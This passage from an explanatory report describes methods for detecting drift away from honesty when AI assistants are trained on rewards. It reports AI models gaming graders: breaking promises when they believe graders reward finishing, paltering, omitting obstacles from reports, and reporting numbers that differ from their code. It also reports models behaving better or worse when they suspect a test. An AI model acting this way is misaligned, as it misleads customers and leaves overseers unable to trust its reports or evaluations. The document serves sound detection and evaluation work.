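0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 2c) = 1 − 1.6c.

This is positive unless the opponent catches more than 62.5% of the false claims. Against a weaker opponent, the reward for informativeness would teach the assistant to invent specifications.

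The information also has to be relevant to the question, or the assistant may pad its answers, as the model trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did. Without this requirement, an assistant that couldn't find a television's resolution could still earn points by giving the television's exact weight.

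## Measuring drift away from accuracy

Any of these rewards can keep rising while the assistant's answers get less accurate. This is drift, a growing gap during training between what gets rewarded and what is accurate. To detect it, a developer needs four facts about each test answer: the reward it received, the claim it contained, what the model believed, and what is true.

Suppose an AI shop assistant earns a high reward for saying that a television has 8K when its screen is 4K. If the model internally assigns 8K only a 20% probability, the claim is insincere as well as false. At 90%, the claim would be sincere, though just as false and just as highly rewarded. Most measures compare only two of the four elements involved, which are the reward, the claim, the truth and the model's belief, so a developer needs several measures.

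| What the measure compares | Measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and truth | Reward and accuracy plotted together, false acceptances | Whether the model knew better |
| Claim and truth | Error and abstention rates, Cramér's V | Whether the model knew better, and misleading truths |
| Claim and belief | MASK, the Bullshit Index | Sincere errors, and misleading truths |
| Claim and what the model thinks the grader wants | Contrastive belief updates | Falsehoods told out of habit |

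Calibration measures how closely a model's beliefs match the truth. It matters here because of strategic delusion, in which training changes the model's beliefs to suit the reward. The model's claims would still match its beliefs, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

### Reward against truth

The most direct check is to save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and plot each one's average reward and share of right answers. The warning sign is a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic. The size of the gap between the two lines isn't meaningful, because a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. The developer needs an answer key for the test questions but not for the much larger set used in training.

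When evaluators supply the reward, the developer should also track false acceptances, which are wrong answers that evaluators approve. The table shows three invented checkpoints with 100 answers each.

| Checkpoint | Right answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% |
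| B | 60 | 80 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 30% |
| C | 80 | 88 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 14% |

Between A and B, approval rises but accuracy doesn't, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators. At C, accuracy is up and fewer of the approvals are wrong, but evaluators miss 60% of the errors in the work they review, compared with 30% at A. The remaining errors have become harder to notice, and a developer who recorded only accuracy would not know it. If accuracy stops improving, further training may make these errors even harder to notice.

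### Claims against the facts

An assistant whose claims depend on the facts will say different things about different televisions. Cramér's V, a standard statistic named after the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, measures how strong this dependence is. It starts from a table that counts how often each claim goes with each state of affairs:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))).

Here n is the number of cases and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts are from those expected if claims were unrelated to the facts. V is 0 if the mix of claims is the same whatever the facts are, and 1 if the facts completely determine the claim.

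In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues compared what the product sheet showed (present, absent or not specified) with what the assistant told the customer. V fell from 0.575 before training on immediate satisfaction to 0.269 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 0.278 to 0.334, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages given earlier for Llama 3 8B produce the same two values, to within rounding, if the three situations are equally common.

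V has no sign, so an assistant that denied every feature on the sheet and claimed every missing one could score as high as an accurate one. A low V is also ambiguous. Answering "yes" to every customer and answering "I can't tell" to every customer are equally unrelated to the facts, but only the first leads people to buy the wrong television. Reports of V therefore need to include counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

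#### The rate at which models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that counts abstentions separately. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines its "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get fully right, including those it answered partially or not at all. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92%. The lowest rate on the test's current results page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

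The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so Astra's 51% doesn't mean that 51% of its answers were false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly at the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right, 20 wrong and leaves 60 blank has a rate of 25%, although it gives twice as many false answers.

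The firm also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of questions, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about half as bad as a right answer is good. Argon was not among the top three net scores despite its very low hallucination rate, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

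Scores can be compared over time only if the test questions stay the same. The firm revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed. Astra's 51% dates from before the revision and Argon's 4% from after it, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

### Claims against beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) objects that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, even though a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. MASK elicits what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else and checks whether it contradicts that belief. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest.

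The test has more than 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists their six kinds. Some concern well-known facts. In others, the model's instructions contain facts the user can't see and encourage it to give the user a false story, much as a shop might tell its assistant to hide that a specification is blank. The rest test whether a model stands by a falsehood it has told, invents statistics, continues a draft that contains falsehoods, or writes disinformation on request.

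MASK counts a false statement as honest if the model believes it. It also depends on correctly identifying what the model believes, so a model that conceals a belief even without pressure will appear consistent, like the models Cooney and colleagues trained to deny what they believed.

#### The Bullshit Index

MASK looks for contradictions, but a model may also pay no attention to its beliefs. In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true or false. Liang and colleagues turned this into a number by measuring how closely a model's yes-or-no claims follow its beliefs:

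Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

- M₁ is the model's average belief, as a probability, in the statements it claims are true.
- M₀ is its average belief in the statements it claims are false.
- σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs.
- q is the share of statements it claims are true.

The quantity r is an ordinary correlation, and the vertical bars remove its sign. Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four televisions having 8K. If it says "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others, M₁ is 0.85, M₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5. This gives r = 0.99 and an index of 0.01. The table compares other ways of answering.

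| Claims about the four sets | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

The systematic liar in the third row gets the same low index as the sincere assistant, as Frankfurt's distinction requires, so a developer also has to check the sign of r to tell them apart. In the shop, training on satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. The index used the model's multiple-choice probabilities as a measure of its beliefs, which is convenient but may not capture its actual beliefs.

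The last row shows a practical problem. If every claim is "yes", there are no "no" claims to average, so the index can't be calculated. If an assistant says "yes" to 99 customers in 100, the index can be calculated, but it depends heavily on the belief behind a single "no". Since a reward for pleasing customers pushes an assistant towards always saying "yes", the index is least reliable in the runs that drift furthest.

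A correlation also does not depend on the overall level of belief. If the four probabilities were 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.02, answering yes, yes, no, no would still give an index of about 0.01, even though the assistant would be claiming 8K for two sets that, by its own estimates, probably lack it. A developer can catch this by counting the "yes" answers for which the model's belief is below 50%.

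#### True statements that mislead

If a customer's set has 4K, an assistant can still mislead them by saying "Several sets in this range have 8K." The statement is true and the assistant believes it, so it passes every check described so far. In the shop, this paltering, or misleading with true statements, became 57.8% more frequent after training, a larger rise than for empty praise, vague qualifiers or unsupported claims. An assistant that does long tasks can also mislead by omitting things from its report. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles when reporting their work.

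Finding such statements takes a judge who knows what the user needed to hear. Liang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and compared its verdicts with people's. It matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, but the people hardly agreed among themselves, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When at least 80% of them agreed, the model's verdict always matched theirs. The developer can trust the model on blatant cases, but a small change in the total probably doesn't mean much.

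The test's instructions also affect how many unsupported claims an assistant makes. When the researchers told assistants to serve both the customer and a company with other interests, GPT-4o mini made 26.1% more unsupported claims. A developer should therefore use the same instructions at every checkpoint, and include some that give the assistant a reason to mislead.

### Claims against what the model thinks the grader wants

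A model can also adjust its claims to whoever it thinks is grading them. If the grader rewards honesty, such a model behaves just like an honest one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI collaborated on the work.

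1. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one collection, graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each collection, so that the copies acquire opposite beliefs. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaved, because a model might simply imitate that.
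3. Both copies get the same programming task, in which the model must either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.
4. The difference between the two copies shows how far the behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader.

The researchers applied this to two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

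| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in the table grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. For their tests of coding style, the researchers measure such gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit as percentages approach 100% or 0%. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

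The researchers first changed only the models' beliefs about the grader, but the models then drew conclusions about everyone else, for instance that users must want what graders reward. A model that changed its behaviour might therefore have been trying to serve the user. Setting the grader's preference against the user's removes this explanation. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. One such model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so.

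To check the method, they trained three models to please a known party (graders, users or OpenAI's leadership) and applied it to each. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The o3 result needs more caution. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either collection than before, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The released o3 had further training, so these figures don't describe it.

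The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that graders reward honesty. An ordinary honesty test, whose purpose is easy to guess, might therefore have shown an improvement. Reading the model's written reasoning would only partly help, because the two checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at them in 39% to 42%.

The method does not detect habits. An assistant that learned to say "yes" to customers without any idea of a grader would keep saying it whichever documents it had read. The method is also expensive, because each comparison requires training two copies of the model.

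### When the measurement drifts

#### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

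A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this distinction and complains that Anthropic reports little about how awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

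A simple experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative and comes from one environment. The same post describes a failure that counting cheating alone would miss. Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat on most of the tasks, but some of its reports gave numbers that differed from those in its code.

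A model can also look worse when it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models all did worse in a safety test than in similar real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, and that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The test was about respecting warnings. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed this, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose did. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

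A model can appear to become more honest during training when it has only become more likely to suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a model makes false claims in 30% of ordinary conversations but only 10% of those it suspects are tests. If training raises the share of test questions that arouse suspicion from 20% to 90%, the measured rate of false claims falls from 26% to 12%, even though the rate in ordinary conversations is still 30%.

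#### Judges that miss more over time

Most of these measures also rely on a language model to decide which claims are false. If the judge flags a share s of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, and m is the share of all claims it flags, the real share of false claims is

(m − f) / (s − f).

If a judge catches 80% of false claims, wrongly flags 10% of true ones and flags 24% of all claims, the real rate of false claims is 20%. This correction works only while the judge's catch rate (s) and false-flag rate (f) stay the same. If training makes errors harder to notice, so that the judge catches only 60% of them, it will still flag 24% of claims when the real rate has risen to 28%, and the drift won't show up in its results.

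The developer therefore has to re-estimate the judge's accuracy on answers from later checkpoints. AISI did something similar with a model that looks for cheating in transcripts. It estimated how many cases the model missed by testing it on ones that people had identified by hand, and it treats the model's counts as lower bounds. Using judges from several companies also helps, because a judge may favour answers from its own family of models. Artificial Analysis does this in one of its tests, and always gives each check to the same judge so that results stay comparable.

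#### Questions the model has seen

A model that remembers the answer to a test question can get it right while becoming less accurate about everything else. Anthropic checked for such memories in a test of 21 software bugs by asking models about the bugs without showing them any code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later. The researchers also asked about made-up bugs. Sonnet 5 claimed to remember these about as often as real ones, so the three real bugs it appeared to recall are not good evidence of memory.

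Another check is to keep some questions private. On AA-Omniscience, the net scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points on average between public and private questions, so there is little sign that the models had memorised the public ones.

### A routine for one training run

A developer about to train the shop assistant on customers' ratings could do the following. The numbers are suggestions.

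1. **Collect the questions.** Take 300 real customer questions, 100 each about products that have the feature, lack it, or have a sheet that doesn't say. Check the products themselves where possible, because a sheet can be wrong. Keep all 300 out of the training data for both the assistant and the reward model, along with another 300 for the release decision.

2. **Measure the starting model.** Record its reward, right and wrong answers, abstentions, share of "yes" claims, Cramér's V and Bullshit Index. To estimate its beliefs, ask about each product separately, with no customer to please. Have people label 200 answers to find out how many errors the judge misses.

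3. **Repeat this at every checkpoint.** Use the same questions, instructions and judge, and compare the answers question by question. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Treated as two separate samples of 300, the fall is about 1.7 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. But if 30 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the net loss of 18 is about 2.8 times its standard error, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

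4. **Read the answers that score best.** At each checkpoint, have people with access to the products check 50 of the highest-scoring answers for falsehoods and for truths that mislead. A new trick for pleasing the reward model will usually show up there first. Have them also check a random sample of answers to see whether the judge, or the evaluators, have begun to miss more errors.

5. **Test for suspicion.** Put the questions to the assistant once as customers typed them, and once with a line saying that this is a test of honesty. If the two sets of answers move apart during training, the test results have become a poor guide to what customers hear. For an important model, run the contrastive test on an early and a late checkpoint as well.

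6. **Decide in advance when to stop.** One rule is to pause if the reward rises while errors or false acceptances increase at two checkpoints in a row. A single bad checkpoint may be chance, or a temporary dip like those that Bottman and Oblomkov saw. After a pause, go back to the last good checkpoint and change the reward before continuing.

7. **Use the second set of questions once.** By the end, the developer will have made many choices by looking at the first 300, so those results will be somewhat flattering. If the chosen model does clearly worse on the untouched 300, trust the worse result. After release, check a random sample of real conversations in the same way, including those of customers who gave five stars.
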